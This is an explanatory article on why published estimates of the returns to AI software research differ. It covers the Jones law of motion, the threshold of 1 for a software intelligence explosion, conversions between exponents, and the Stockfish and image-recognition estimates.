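# Why published estimates of the returns to AI software research are often not comparable

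## What is a return to AI software research, and why does it matter whether it exceeds 1?

The return to research is a measure from growth economics that relates the effort people put into improving a technology to the improvement they get. In AI, the technology is usually software, which here means everything that makes an AI system better except more or better computer chips, including the learning algorithm, the training data, the fine-tuning and the code around the model. Researchers write the return as r and most often define it as the number of times software doubles in quality when research effort doubles once. Doubling the effort eventually makes software four times as good if r is 2, and about 1.4 times as good if r is 0.5.

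People are interested in r because AI systems, which already do part of AI research, might come to do all of it. Better software would then supply more research labour, which would improve the software again. In the simplest model, this loop speeds up if r is above 1 and peters out if r is below 1. Writers on the subject call the accelerating case a software intelligence explosion if the stock of computing hardware stays constant.

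Published estimates fall on both sides of 1. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) gives about 0.8 for the chess engine Stockfish and about 1.4 for image recognition. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives a median of 1.2 for the research that AI systems might one day do on their own software. These estimates could all be correct because they measure different things. The chess figure compares the engine's efficiency with the number of tests its developers run, the image figure compares the cost of training with the number of people publishing papers, and the 1.2 is a guess about what extra thinking would achieve if computing power for experiments stopped growing.

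### The Jones law of motion

All three figures are based on an equation that the economist Charles Jones devised for whole economies. In the growth models of the early 1990s, including Paul Romer's, the growth rate was proportional to the amount of research. Doubling the number of researchers in a country should then double its growth rate, and a country that keeps adding researchers should grow faster and faster. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised economies contradicts this prediction, and proposed a modified model. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, restates that model as a single equation, in which the flow of new ideas equals a constant, times the number of researchers, times the existing stock of ideas raised to a power φ that is less than 1.

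Writers on AI software use a slightly more general version, the Jones law of motion:

(dA/dt)/A = θ A^(−β) I^λ

A is the level of software, expressed as a multiplier, so doubling A halves the computing power needed for the same result. The expression dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, and dividing it by A gives the proportional growth rate, such as 50% a year. I is research input, the effort going into research per unit of time. The constant θ only sets the units and the overall pace.

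The exponent β describes how fast improvements get harder to find as software gets better. If β is 1, each doubling of software halves the percentage growth that the same research effort produces. If β is 0, past progress makes no difference to present research, which is Romer's case. The exponent λ describes what happens when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling them multiplies the pace by only about 1.4, because some of them duplicate each other's work. In Jones's notation, β is 1 − φ, and λ is 1.

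The best-known evidence for a β above 0 comes from computer chips. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated that maintaining the regular doubling of chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Growth stayed steady only because research effort grew enough to offset the falling yield per researcher.

The return r is the ratio λ/β. Solving the equation shows that A^β rises over time in proportion to the running total of I^λ. If research input were twice as high in every period, that total would be 2^λ times as high. Once the starting level of software no longer matters, A would be 2^(λ/β) times as high, which amounts to λ/β extra doublings of software. This is the total-input return, since it assumes that all research inputs double together.

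### Estimating the return from two growth rates

Suppose that software grows at a constant rate g_A and research input at a constant rate g_I. The left side of the equation is then constant, so the right side must be constant too. But A^(−β) shrinks at the rate β·g_A while I^λ grows at the rate λ·g_I. The two must cancel:

λ·g_I = β·g_A, and therefore r = λ/β = g_A/g_I

Jones's long-run result is the same identity with λ set to 1, so ideas grow at the population growth rate divided by 1 − φ. Software also returns to this path after a deviation. Growth slows when software is ahead of the path, because the next improvements are harder, and speeds up when software is behind, because input keeps rising.

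If research input doubles every two years and software doubles every year, then in six years input doubles three times and software six times, so r is 2. This calculation needs only two growth rates, which explains why growth-ratio estimates are popular in a field short of data. For the United States economy, Erdil and colleagues divided productivity growth of 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014 by research input growth of 5.15% a year, and got about 0.27.

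The method cannot identify λ and β separately, since values of 1 and 0.5 give the same ratio as 0.5 and 0.25. More elaborate statistics do not help much when both series rise steadily together. In the American data, the two series are so highly correlated (0.974) that 67 annual observations are only about as useful as three for distinguishing λ from β. The growth-ratio estimate also assumes steady growth. For chess it gives 2.4, almost three times the figure from a proper fit.

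Dividing one growth rate by another gives a number for any two rising series, even unrelated ones. Erdil and colleagues tested whether research input drives productivity at all in the American data, and could not reject, at the usual significance level, the possibility that λ is zero. Anyone who believes that more researchers caused the growth needs other grounds, which may well be good, because a precise-looking r is not evidence of causation.

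### Why the threshold is 1

So far research input has grown for reasons outside the equation: companies hired people. Now let AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of hardware. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* writes the input in this case as I = cA, where c is the stock of computing power. Twice as efficient software means twice as much research labour from the same machines. Putting this into the law of motion gives

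(dA/dt)/A = θ c^λ A^(λ−β)

The level of software is now the only variable that affects its growth rate. If λ is larger than β, which is true exactly when r exceeds 1, the exponent is positive and every improvement raises the growth rate. If λ is smaller, every improvement lowers it. If they are equal, software grows exponentially at a constant rate.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the loop with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware runs two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the requirement triples again, to 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress is slowing even though the workforce keeps doubling. But if each doubling takes only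 one and a half times as many papers as the one before, the second takes a month and a half and the third a little over a month. In the Jones law with λ = 1, tripling corresponds to an r of about 0.63, and the one-and-a-half-fold increase to an r of about 1.7. Progress holds a steady pace at r = 1, where each doubling takes twice as many papers as the one before.

In general, each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table follows Forethought's assumptions that the first doubling after full automation takes a month and that λ is 1.

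| Return r | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30 days | 41 | 55 | 74 | 100 |
| 1 | 30 days | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 3 | 30 days | 19 | 12 | 7.6 | 4.8 |

Progress can be fast even when the return is below 1. With r at 0.7, software still improves about thirtyfold within the first year, because automation has given it such a fast start. With r at 3, doubling times shrink so quickly that software would double infinitely many times in about 82 days, which no real technology can do. Forethought expects r to fall as software approaches physical limits, and to reach zero there. A value above 1 therefore means that progress would speed up at first, but we can't infer from it how long that would last.

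The value of r also does not determine how quickly progress accelerates. With an r of 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last if λ is 1, as in the table, but 79% as long if λ is 0.5. Two forecasters who agree on r can still disagree substantially about when software will reach a given level.

### The conditions behind the threshold

The argument depends mostly on the step from I to cA, which holds only if A measures how much research labour the fixed hardware yields. Epoch AI suggests human-equivalent research hours as the unit, but the historical data rarely use it. The image-recognition estimate concerns training efficiency, or how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given performance. Reducing the computing power needed for training does not necessarily allow more copies of the finished model to run on the same chips. For this reason, Epoch AI warned that the line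 it drew at r = 1 across its chart of estimates does not always have much significance.

The threshold for acceleration depends on how much research labour grows with the measured quantity. If each doubling of that quantity brings s doublings of research labour, labour grows as A^s, and the exponent in the growth equation becomes sλ − β. Acceleration then requires r to exceed 1/s, so a measured return of 0.6 is enough if s is 2, but 1.8 is too little if s is one half.

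The derivation also treats labour as the only input to research, but AI researchers learn what works by running experiments, which use computing power. A common way to allow for this is to write research input as L^α C^(1−α), where L is cognitive labour, C is computing power for experiments, and α is the labour share, a weight between 0 and 1. When C stays fixed, the exponent becomes αλ − β. The labour-only return, αλ/β, then has to exceed 1, and it is smaller than λ/β whenever experiments matter. The 1.2 in Forethought's model is a labour-only return. Even this formula assumes that extra thinking can always make up for missing experiments, if imperfectly. Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI point out in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that if progress strictly needs both, the fixed computing power limits research input and no value of λ/β produces an explosion.

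Growing hardware lowers the threshold. In an appendix, Erdil and colleagues analyze an economy that reinvests its output in capital. Growth in that economy explodes once r plus the exponent on capital in production exceeds 1, so with an exponent of 0.3, an r above 0.7 is enough. The threshold of 1 for r applies to the software-only loop, and an estimate just below it does not rule out an explosion that also draws on new chips.

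A further condition is that Jones's law still holds when research labour grows by orders of magnitude within a few years, as it does in the scenario. Jones wrote the law for economies in which researchers and productivity grow by a few percent a year. Ho and Whitfill note that it puts no limit on parallel work, so an unlimited number of researchers would produce unlimited progress at once, even though experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. That seems a good reason to trust the law for the direction of the first few doublings but not for much beyond them.

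### Who publishes the estimates

Most estimates come from two organisations. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on trends in AI, fits the Jones law to historical data on particular kinds of software. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, starts from Epoch AI's results and adjusts them for a future in which AI does the research. The two sets of estimates are therefore not independent. Individual researchers also publish estimates, often in essays and forum posts.

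Their definitions differ in four ways. Some count research input in people or papers, others in spending or in a mix of staff and computing power. The output, A, may be training efficiency, runtime efficiency (how little computing power it takes to run a finished model), or a broader measure that includes new capabilities. The Jones law relates progress to research effort per unit of time, whereas Forethought defines r by the doubling of cumulative research effort, the total up to a given date. Some estimates apply when computing power for experiments grows alongside the research workforce, while others are meant to measure the returns that would remain if that computing power stopped growing.

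## Does the figure count doublings, extra effort or a faster pace?

If r is 1.4, doubling research effort makes software about 2.6 (2^1.4) times as good, not 1.4 times. Economists call r an elasticity because it gives the approximate percentage improvement in software from a 1% increase in research effort.

Authors don't always report r. Some give the exponent β, others the fall in cost, and others the speed-up they expect from extra researchers. Most of these can be converted into r, but some conversions need a second number.

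### Equivalent ways of writing r

If doubling research effort doubles software r times, then:

- software improves by a factor of 2^r for each doubling of effort;
- effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) to double software once;
- the cost of a fixed result, meaning the computing power it takes, falls by 1 − 2^(−r) for each doubling of effort;
- β = λ/r, which is 1/r if λ is 1;
- φ, the exponent that growth economists use, is 1 − β.

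The last two columns of the table assume that λ is 1.

| r | Software multiple per effort doubling | Effort multiple per software doubling | Cost fall per effort doubling | β | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 4.00 | 29% | 2.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.7 | 1.62 | 2.69 | 38% | 1.43 | −0.43 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 50% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.4 | 2.64 | 1.64 | 62% | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 8.00 | 1.26 | 88% | 0.33 | 0.67 |

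Mistaking β for r reverses the conclusion. A β of 0.71 corresponds to an r of 1.4, which is above the threshold for acceleration, while a β of 1.43 corresponds to an r of 0.7, which is below it. The threshold for φ is 0. At that value, a given number of researchers adds the same absolute amount to the level of software no matter how much researchers have already found.

Converting β into r also requires λ. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a β of 2.4 for technology in the economy as a whole and a λ of 3/4, so r is 0.75/2.4, or about 0.31. A reader who assumed that λ was 1 would get 0.42. The lower figure matches the rest of the calculation, in which research effort growing at 4% a year produces technological growth of 1.25% a year.

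Writing about manufacturing often reports cost falls, using an experience curve to show how much cheaper a product becomes each time the total number of units ever made doubles. A cost fall of 20% per doubling would correspond to an r of 0.32, but the two figures measure different things. Forethought cites experience curves as indirect support for its formula, but notes that they count units produced rather than research done, and that the savings are thought to come mainly from practice.

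Percentages also make high returns look more alike than they are. Forethought quotes an r of about 7 for computing hardware over its history and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, and warns that both may be somewhat too high. Here r is the number of times the cost of computing halves when cumulative research spending doubles. Expressed as percentage falls in cost, the two estimates would be 99% and 97%. Yet software with an r of 7 would improve 128-fold per doubling of effort, compared with 32-fold for an r of 5.

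### Reading r from a count of papers

Forethought's toy example of AI researchers writing papers uses effort multiples, which can be converted directly to r. If each doubling of efficiency needs three times as many papers as the last, then 2^(1/r) = 3, so r is log 2/log 3, or about 0.63. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as many, r is log 2/log 1.5, or about 1.7.

The change in time per doubling is the growth in papers needed divided by the growth in the workforce, which doubles whenever efficiency does. In the accelerating case, each doubling therefore takes 1.5/2, or 75%, as long as the last. If the first takes 2 months, the infinite series of doublings takes 8 months in total, at which point efficiency in the toy example would become infinite.

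The same division confirms two figures that Forethought gives outside the toy example. With an r of 0.7, the next doubling requires 2.69 times as much work, split among twice as many researchers, so it takes 35% longer. With an r of 3, it requires 1.26 times as much work, again split among twice as many researchers, so it takes 63% as long.

These conversions assume a λ of 1, because each AI in the example writes one paper a month no matter how many others there are. If the AIs slowed each other down, the same paper counts would imply a different r.

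### The immediate effect on pace

A separate question is how much faster research would immediately go if the number of researchers doubled. In its simulation of a software intelligence explosion, Forethought represents this effect with p, the number of times the pace of progress doubles when parallel labour doubles. The median value of p is 0.3, the product of a λ of 0.6 and a labour share of 0.5. The labour share is included because computing power for experiments does not double along with the researchers. At the median, progress would be 2^0.3, or about 1.23, times as fast. Forethought's range for p is 0.15 to 0.6, which would make progress 1.11 to 1.52 times as fast.

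The same simulation has a median r of 1.2, so doubling the labour eventually makes software 2.3 times as good as it would otherwise have been. A 23% gain in speed can produce such a large gain in level because it fades slowly. If research labour has been growing steadily, doubles overnight and then resumes its old growth rate, software starts to pull ahead of its former path. The median values imply a β of only 0.25, so each extra doubling of the software level lowers its growth rate by about 16%. After 1.2 extra doublings, this loss has cancelled the original gain, and software grows at its old rate again from a higher level.

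If β were 0.5 instead, the same 23% boost would be used up after 0.6 extra doublings, and r would be 0.6. An observer who saw only the immediate speed-up could not tell these cases apart.

Forecasts of what happens on the day AI takes over the research are therefore about pace. Forethought imagines replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. The increase in the number of researchers multiplies the pace by 30^0.3, or 2.8. The increase in thinking speed has a larger effect, multiplying it by 30^0.5, or 5.5, because a faster researcher doesn't duplicate anyone's work. Together, they provide 900 times as much labour and make progress about 15 times as fast. This calculation doesn't use the return r. After comparing the result with surveys of researchers and other evidence, Forethought settled on a median speed-up of 8.

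### The same r with different accelerations

Once AI does all the research on fixed hardware, r determines whether progress speeds up, but p also affects how quickly it does so. Each doubling of software takes

2^(p(1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before. This is the factor 2^(β−λ) from the Jones law, with p in place of λ and p/r in place of β. The table applies it to several pairs of values, holding r constant throughout.

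| r | p | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Software doublings until the pace doubles | Software doublings until the pace is tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1 | 89% | 6 | 20 |
| 1.2 | 0.3 | 97% | 20 | 66 |
| 1.39 | 1.4 | 76% | 2.6 | 8.5 |
| 1.39 | 0.3 | 94% | 12 | 40 |
| 2.5 | 0.3 | 88% | 5.6 | 18 |

With an r of 1.2, software has to double 6 times before the pace of progress doubles if p is 1, and 20 times if p is 0.3. An r of 2.5 with a p of 0.3 gives almost the same acceleration as an r of 1.2 with a p of 1.

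The acceleration is weaker still in Forethought's simulation, because r falls steadily as software approaches its limits. The value of r starts at 1.2 and falls to 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach those limits. Most of the speed in the central case therefore comes from the initial eightfold jump, and very little comes from the feedback loop afterwards.

The two rows with an r of 1.39 show how much this matters for forecasts. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) averages Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three areas of AI research and gets a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. It sets aside bottlenecks in computing power, so λ serves as p. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the pace of progress rises tenfold in about 17 months. With the same r and starting speed but a p of 0.3, the tenfold rise takes about six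 years.

I would not put much weight on the 17 months, because a λ of 1.40 is a strange value.

It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which would mean they help each other more than they get in each other's way. Jones's model rules this out by assuming that λ is at most 1. Historical data also give much better estimates of the ratio of λ and β than of either one separately. With λ at 1 and the same r, the tenfold rise would take about 23 months.

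One measure of acceleration requires only r. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), each 1% increase in cumulative research raises the growth rate by r − 1 percent, if the research total excludes duplicated work. With an r of 1.2, that is 0.2%. But p still affects how long the extra research takes to accumulate, so forecasting dates requires both r and p.

### Other figures with similar names

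*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) uses r for the exponent in the equation dA/dt = kA^r, where k is a constant, rather than for λ/β. In the software loop this exponent equals 1 + λ − β. Growth is exponential when the exponent is 1, faster than exponential above 1 and slower below, so the threshold is 1 for both measures, but their other values differ. If λ is 1, a return of 0.5 corresponds to an exponent of 0, which means that software improves by the same absolute amount every year. With the same λ, a return of 3 corresponds to an exponent of 1.67. Forethought's median return of 1.2 corresponds to an exponent of 1.05, with p again in place of λ.

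*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) uses the difference λ − β, which equals β(r − 1) and has its threshold at 0. With Chan and colleagues' values, the difference is 0.39. Someone who mistook 0.39 for a return would conclude that progress fizzles out, but the return is 1.39. Ord's exponent for the same values is also 1.39, but only because β is very close to 1.

Economists who study firms use a different measure, the "rate of return to R&D", which is the money gained per unit of money invested. *Measuring the Returns to R&D* (Hall, Mairesse and Mohnen, 2009) reviewed decades of estimates and found that rates of return in developed economies were most likely between 20% and 30%. A rate of 25% means that an extra dollar of research capital (the accumulated value of past research spending) adds 25 cents a year to output, before depreciation, so it is not equivalent to an r of 0.25.

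Firm studies also report elasticities, which centre on about 0.08. Hall and colleagues relate the elasticity γ to the rate of return ρ with the formula γ = ρ(K/Y), where K is the firm's research capital and Y is its yearly output. An elasticity of 0.08 corresponds to a rate of return of 24% if research capital is worth a third of yearly output, and 80% if it is worth a tenth. Even the elasticity is not r, because it describes the firm's output of goods and services, while r describes the level of the technology.

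No formula converts a firm's rate of return into r, and the threshold of 1 does not apply to it. Firms compare the rate they expect with the cost of capital, and Hall and colleagues expect the two to be roughly equal, apart from allowances for risk. Two companies could therefore expect similar rates of return even if one works on a technology that improves quickly and the other on one that barely improves, because each would keep investing until the next dollar was no longer worth spending.

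## Does the figure refer to one year's research or to all research so far?

Doubling research effort can mean doubling the number of people working this year or doubling the total work done since the field began. If 100 people work on a problem for twenty years, the total doubles from 1,000 researcher-years to 2,000 over the second decade, even though the yearly effort stays the same.

The Jones law contains yearly research, I, but not cumulative research, R. Yearly research is a flow, and cumulative research is the stock it adds up to. The level of software, A, is also a stock, but of results rather than research, so two fields with the same R can have very different levels of A.

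Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, define r in terms of cumulative research because today's technology builds on all the effort made so far, so doubling the workforce overnight does not immediately double the level of the technology. The growth-ratio method uses yearly research. The two approaches agree under some conditions but can differ severalfold.

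### Solving the law of motion

The Jones law gives the growth rate of software at each moment. Multiplying both sides by A^β gives

A^(β−1) dA/dt = θ I^λ

The left side is the speed at which A^β rises, divided by β. Adding up both sides from a starting date to a later date t gives the solution that Erdil and colleagues use for their estimates:

A(t)^β = A(0)^β + βθQ(t), where Q(t) is the running total of I^λ since the starting date

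Past research affects software only through Q. If λ is 1, Q equals cumulative research R, counted from the starting date. If λ is below 1, a year with twice as many researchers adds less than twice as much to Q.

Once A(0) is too small to matter, each doubling of Q doubles software 1/β times. How often software doubles for each doubling of R then depends on how the research was spread over time. There are two cases in which the answer is λ/β, the total-input return:

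- Yearly research has been growing at a constant rate for a long time. R then grows at the same rate as I, and Q grows λ times as fast, so software doubles λ/β times for each doubling of R.
- λ is 1 and the starting level is negligible. Q and R are then identical, and software doubles 1/β times for each doubling of R, however unevenly the research was spread.

The starting level matters because analysts rarely count research from the beginning of a field. Suppose β and λ are both 1, so the return r is 1, and a field already has 100 researcher-years behind it. Ten more researcher-years improve software by 10%, and the next ten improve it by 9%. An analyst who leaves out the first 100 sees research double from 10 to 20 while software improves by 9%, and so estimates a return of 0.13 instead of 1.

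The same problem appears on a small scale in Forethought's toy example, where successive doublings take 2, 6 and 18 papers, tripling each time. Counted from zero, the total goes from 2 to 8 to 26, so it first quadruples and then grows 3.25-fold. If the field already had one paper at the start, the total goes from 1 to 3 to 9 to 27, which also triples each time. Forethought notes that counting the work between doublings and counting all the work so far lead to similar results, and in this example the two agree exactly once the earlier paper is included.

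Forethought uses this equivalence for an r of 0.7, where cumulative research has to grow 2.69-fold for each doubling of software. The next doubling takes 1.69 times all the research done so far, and the last one took 63% of it, so the work required also grows 2.69-fold from one doubling to the next.

### When yearly research stays constant

If the 100 people work for 20 years, again with β and λ at 1 and a negligible starting level, software is twice as good after 20 years as after 10, because cumulative research has doubled. Its growth rate falls from 10% a year in year 10 to 5% in year 20 and averages about 7%. Measured against cumulative research, the return is 1, which is correct. The growth ratio is undefined, because it divides that 7% by the growth in yearly research, which is zero when the number of people stays constant.

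A little growth in the workforce makes the ratio finite but hardly more useful. If the number of researchers rises by 1% a year over the 20 years, software grows by about 7.4% a year in the second decade. The growth ratio is then about 7.4, even though the true r is still 1.

The ratio fails because software has not reached its steady path. In the solution above, the gap between A^β and its steady path, as a proportion of that path, halves each time I^λ doubles. If I grows 1% a year and λ is 1, each doubling takes about 70 years. The growth-ratio method therefore works best in fields where research has expanded many times over, and can be badly wrong where it has expanded slowly.

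When λ is below 1, the return to cumulative research also depends on how the work is spread over time. Suppose λ and β are both 0.5, so r is still 1. If 100 people work for ten years and then continue for another ten, Q doubles in the second decade and software becomes four times as good as it was after the first. If 200 people had worked for just the first ten years instead, they would have done the same 2,000 researcher-years, but software would be only twice as good as 100 people would have made it in that time. The return to doubling cumulative research is 2 in the first case and 1 in the second, because spreading the same total over more years avoids duplication.

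Erdil and colleagues describe a better rough method for cases where λ is known. Comparing software growth with the growth of Q instead of I gives 1/β, which is then multiplied by λ to get r. The count has to begin early enough for A(0)^β to be small compared with later values. It is hard to tell how early that is without already knowing β.

### When yearly research suddenly jumps

Automation would have the opposite effect, quickly raising yearly research far above its past level. Suppose a field has accumulated 500 researcher-years and now has 100 researchers, as it would after growing 20% a year for a long time. AI then raises research input overnight to the equivalent of 1,000 people, and it stays there. Keeping input constant after the jump leaves out the feedback from better software and isolates the effect of the jump. The table assumes that β and λ are both 1.

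| Years after the jump | Cumulative research | Software level | Software doublings per doubling of cumulative research | Software doublings per doubling of yearly research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 1 | – | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 1.5 | 2,000 | 4 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 4.5 | 5,000 | 10 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 9.5 | 10,000 | 20 | 1 | 1.30 |

Yearly research grew tenfold (3.3 doublings) at the start, but software took years to respond. Someone comparing the two would find a return anywhere from 0 to well above 1, depending on when they measured it.

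The cumulative measure gives the right answer only because λ is 1. With λ and β at 0.5, cumulative research still doubles in half a year, but software improves by only 34%, or 0.42 doublings. In general, just after a k-fold jump, cumulative research grows k times as fast as before and software grows k^λ times as fast. The return per doubling of cumulative research is then r·k^(λ−1), or about a third of r for a tenfold jump with λ at 0.5.

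If AI does all the research on fixed hardware, yearly research I is proportional to software A. Substituting I = cA into the Jones law and comparing the growth of A with that of cumulative research R shows that, after enough doublings, software doubles 1/(1 + β − λ) times each time R doubles. Like λ/β, this number exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, but the two values can otherwise differ.

### Defined by the total, calibrated on the workforce

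Forethought's estimates mix the two ways of counting. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* asks how many times software doubles when cumulative cognitive research doubles, but proposes to estimate this from how many times software has doubled with each doubling of the number of human researchers. Davidson and colleagues define r using cumulative inputs in one footnote and the growth rates of inputs and outputs in the next. They then ask what happens when the number of researchers doubles.

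The choice between total research and the research workforce matters little if the workforce has been growing steadily for several doublings, because the total then doubles about as often as the workforce does. In a field that starts from nothing and grows exponentially, total research grows twice as fast as the workforce after one doubling, 14% faster after three and 3% faster after five. Forethought starts from the image-recognition estimate of about 1.4, which covers ten years when the number of authors doubled roughly every 13 months. That is about nine doublings, so the choice makes very little difference here.

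Forethought's simulation is also unaffected by this distinction, because it uses an initial speed-up and the change in each doubling time, and never calculates progress from cumulative research.

The cumulative definition would be misleading if applied directly to the moment of automation. Forethought's scenario has 900 times as much research labour as before. If software growth kept pace with cumulative labour, it would become 900 times as fast, and software that had been doubling every three months would double about every two and a half hours. With Forethought's median speed-up of 8, the first doubling takes about 11 days. It takes longer because some work is duplicated and computing power for experiments is short, and a total of hours worked doesn't account for either.

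Forethought gives a theoretical argument for relating software to cumulative effort. If a field contains many independent problems whose difficulty varies over orders of magnitude, each doubling of cumulative effort should solve a similar number of them. If each solution improves software by some percentage, each doubling of cumulative effort brings a fixed number of doublings in software. Forethought calls this speculative and lists the formula among the assumptions most likely to overturn its analysis. The Jones law gives the same relationship when λ is 1, so the argument mostly supports the shape of the curve and provides little evidence about what happens when far more researchers work at once.

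### The Stockfish estimates

The difference between a growth ratio and a full fit is largest for Stockfish, the open-source chess engine. Its developers test proposed changes on a public platform, and Erdil and colleagues used the number of tests completed per day as their measure of research input. For output, they converted 255 measurements of playing strength into equivalent savings in computing time.

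Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, which gives a growth ratio of 2.4. Erdil and colleagues then fitted the Jones law to the two series. They needed to include a random element that allows for sudden jumps, because efficiency jumped in 2020, when Stockfish began to evaluate positions with a small neural network.

| Quantity | Best fit | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
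| β | 0.476 | 0.066 |
| λ | 0.392 | 0.079 |
| r = λ/β | 0.825 | 0.15 |

With an r of 0.825 and tests growing at 23% a year, software would grow at a steady 19% a year. The actual rate of 55% implies that Stockfish started far below its steady path and was still catching up.

Q was catching up with its steady path slowly because λ is small. Ten years of growth at 23% multiply the number of tests by about eight, but eight times as many tests add only about 2.3 times as much to Q. At that rate, the gap takes more than eight years to halve. Q was rising largely because time was passing, as it does when yearly research is constant. If the rate of testing is constant, the fitted β implies 2.1 doublings of software per doubling of cumulative tests, which is fairly close to the growth ratio.

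Erdil and colleagues prove a related result for research that rises continuously. The growth ratio approaches the true r as λ becomes large, even if growth isn't steady. When λ is large, the most recent and largest inputs get almost all the weight in Q, so the total follows the current level of research. When λ is small, research from years ago counts nearly as much as today's.

The 2020 jump may also contribute to the gap. In the growth ratio, the jump counts as a result of the growth in testing, while in the fitted model part of it can be due to luck. But jumps of that size are uncommon in simulated runs of the fitted model, so the model does not describe the history perfectly.

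The return to cumulative research, calculated from the Stockfish exponents, depends on how the research builds up. The last row shows a hypothetical case in which the engine does all its own research on fixed hardware.

| How research builds up | Software doublings per doubling of cumulative research | With the Stockfish exponents |
|---|---|---|
| Constant every year | 1/β | 2.1 |
| Steady exponential growth | λ/β | 0.82 |
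| In step with software, on fixed hardware | 1/(1 + β − λ) | 0.92 |

Under the fitted equation that produced the 2.1, chess software is slightly below the threshold for acceleration, but a reader who saw only that figure might conclude that it is well above.

The Stockfish data contain some evidence that testing drives progress. If testing had no effect, a result this strong would occur only about 0.4% of the time. Erdil and colleagues also fitted two versions of the model to the first 80% of the data, one with λ free and the other with λ fixed at zero. The version with λ free made the remaining 20% about 16 times as probable as the other version did. That advantage is modest, and it could shrink if developers ran more tests whenever progress looked promising, because progress would then also drive testing. Erdil and colleagues looked for a way to correct for this and found none.

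The standard error of 0.15 covers only random variation within the chosen model. Erdil and colleagues note that the form of the random element substantially affects λ, β and r, and that there is little theoretical basis for choosing it. Even with the stated error, 0.825 is only a little more than one standard error below 1, so the estimate does not rule out acceleration. Epoch AI nevertheless gives this estimate more weight than its estimates for other kinds of software, because the chess data are the best available.

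### Estimates from a single growth rate

For other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of efficiency growth over a period of years, not a detailed history. They compared that rate with the number of people publishing on the subject. Two of their examples, SAT solvers and linear programming, are older branches of computer science. SAT solvers search for values that make a logical formula true, and linear programming finds the best solution to a problem with linear constraints.

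| Software | Period | Efficiency doubled every | Growth ratio | Fitted median r | 90% range for r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

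The Jones law has three unknown constants, β, λ and θ, and fitting it requires at least four measurements of software. An average growth rate provides only two, one at each end of the period. Erdil and colleagues therefore used Bayesian inference. They began with a prior, a broad range of values they considered possible for the constants before seeing the data, then gave more weight to the values that made the observed growth likely.

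The prior for r had a median of 1 and a 90% range from 0.027 to 37.5. For image recognition, the single growth rate narrowed this range to between 0.82 and 2.42. The narrower range is informative if the Jones law and the count of authors are right. A single growth rate cannot test either assumption, because a model with this many adjustable constants can match it whether or not the model is true.

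The close agreement for image recognition is also weaker confirmation than it looks. Erdil and colleagues chose priors under which research and software both typically grow at a steady exponential rate. Under steady growth, r equals the growth ratio, so a fitted median close to the ratio partly reflects that choice. The Stockfish fit, which used a detailed history, differed from the ratio by a factor of three.

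In all four cases, the fitted median is lower than the growth ratio and closer to 1, the median of the prior. The proportional difference is largest for linear programming, where the growth ratio is 1.51 and the median is 1.08. According to Erdil and colleagues, a fit to a single data point tends to explain slow progress partly by steeply diminishing returns, and the result is sensitive to how they set the initial pace in the prior. The estimate for linear programming ranges from 0.25 to 3.10, so the data are compatible with both strong acceleration and a rapid slowdown.

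Only the range for SAT solvers is entirely above 1, and its data are the roughest. Erdil and colleagues derived the two-year doubling time by combining the classic two-year doubling time for hardware with a statement in the abstract of a 2020 study that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware to progress in the field. Progress on individual problems was sometimes much faster or slower.

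### Why β and λ remain uncertain

A single growth rate constrains β and λ separately much less than it constrains their ratio, r. For image recognition, the upper end of the 90% range for r is about three times the lower end. The range for λ runs from 0.29 to 6.02, a factor of more than 20, and the range for β from 0.22 to 4.05. According to the fit, doubling the number of researchers could therefore make progress anywhere from 1.2 to 65 times as fast, which is too wide a range to help forecast the immediate effect of automation.

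Distinguishing λ from β requires a change in how fast research effort grows, such as a hiring surge or a funding cut, so more years of steady growth would not help. Researchers can then estimate λ from the immediate response of software growth and β from how quickly that response fades. Stockfish provided some of this variation, because the amount of testing did not rise in step with efficiency.

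The figure of about three useful observations for the American economy comes from a rule of thumb that Erdil and colleagues give. If the logarithms of the two series have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of observations for estimating β and λ separately is the actual number times 1 − ρ². At a correlation of 0.9, 100 observations count as about 19, and at 0.99 as about 2.

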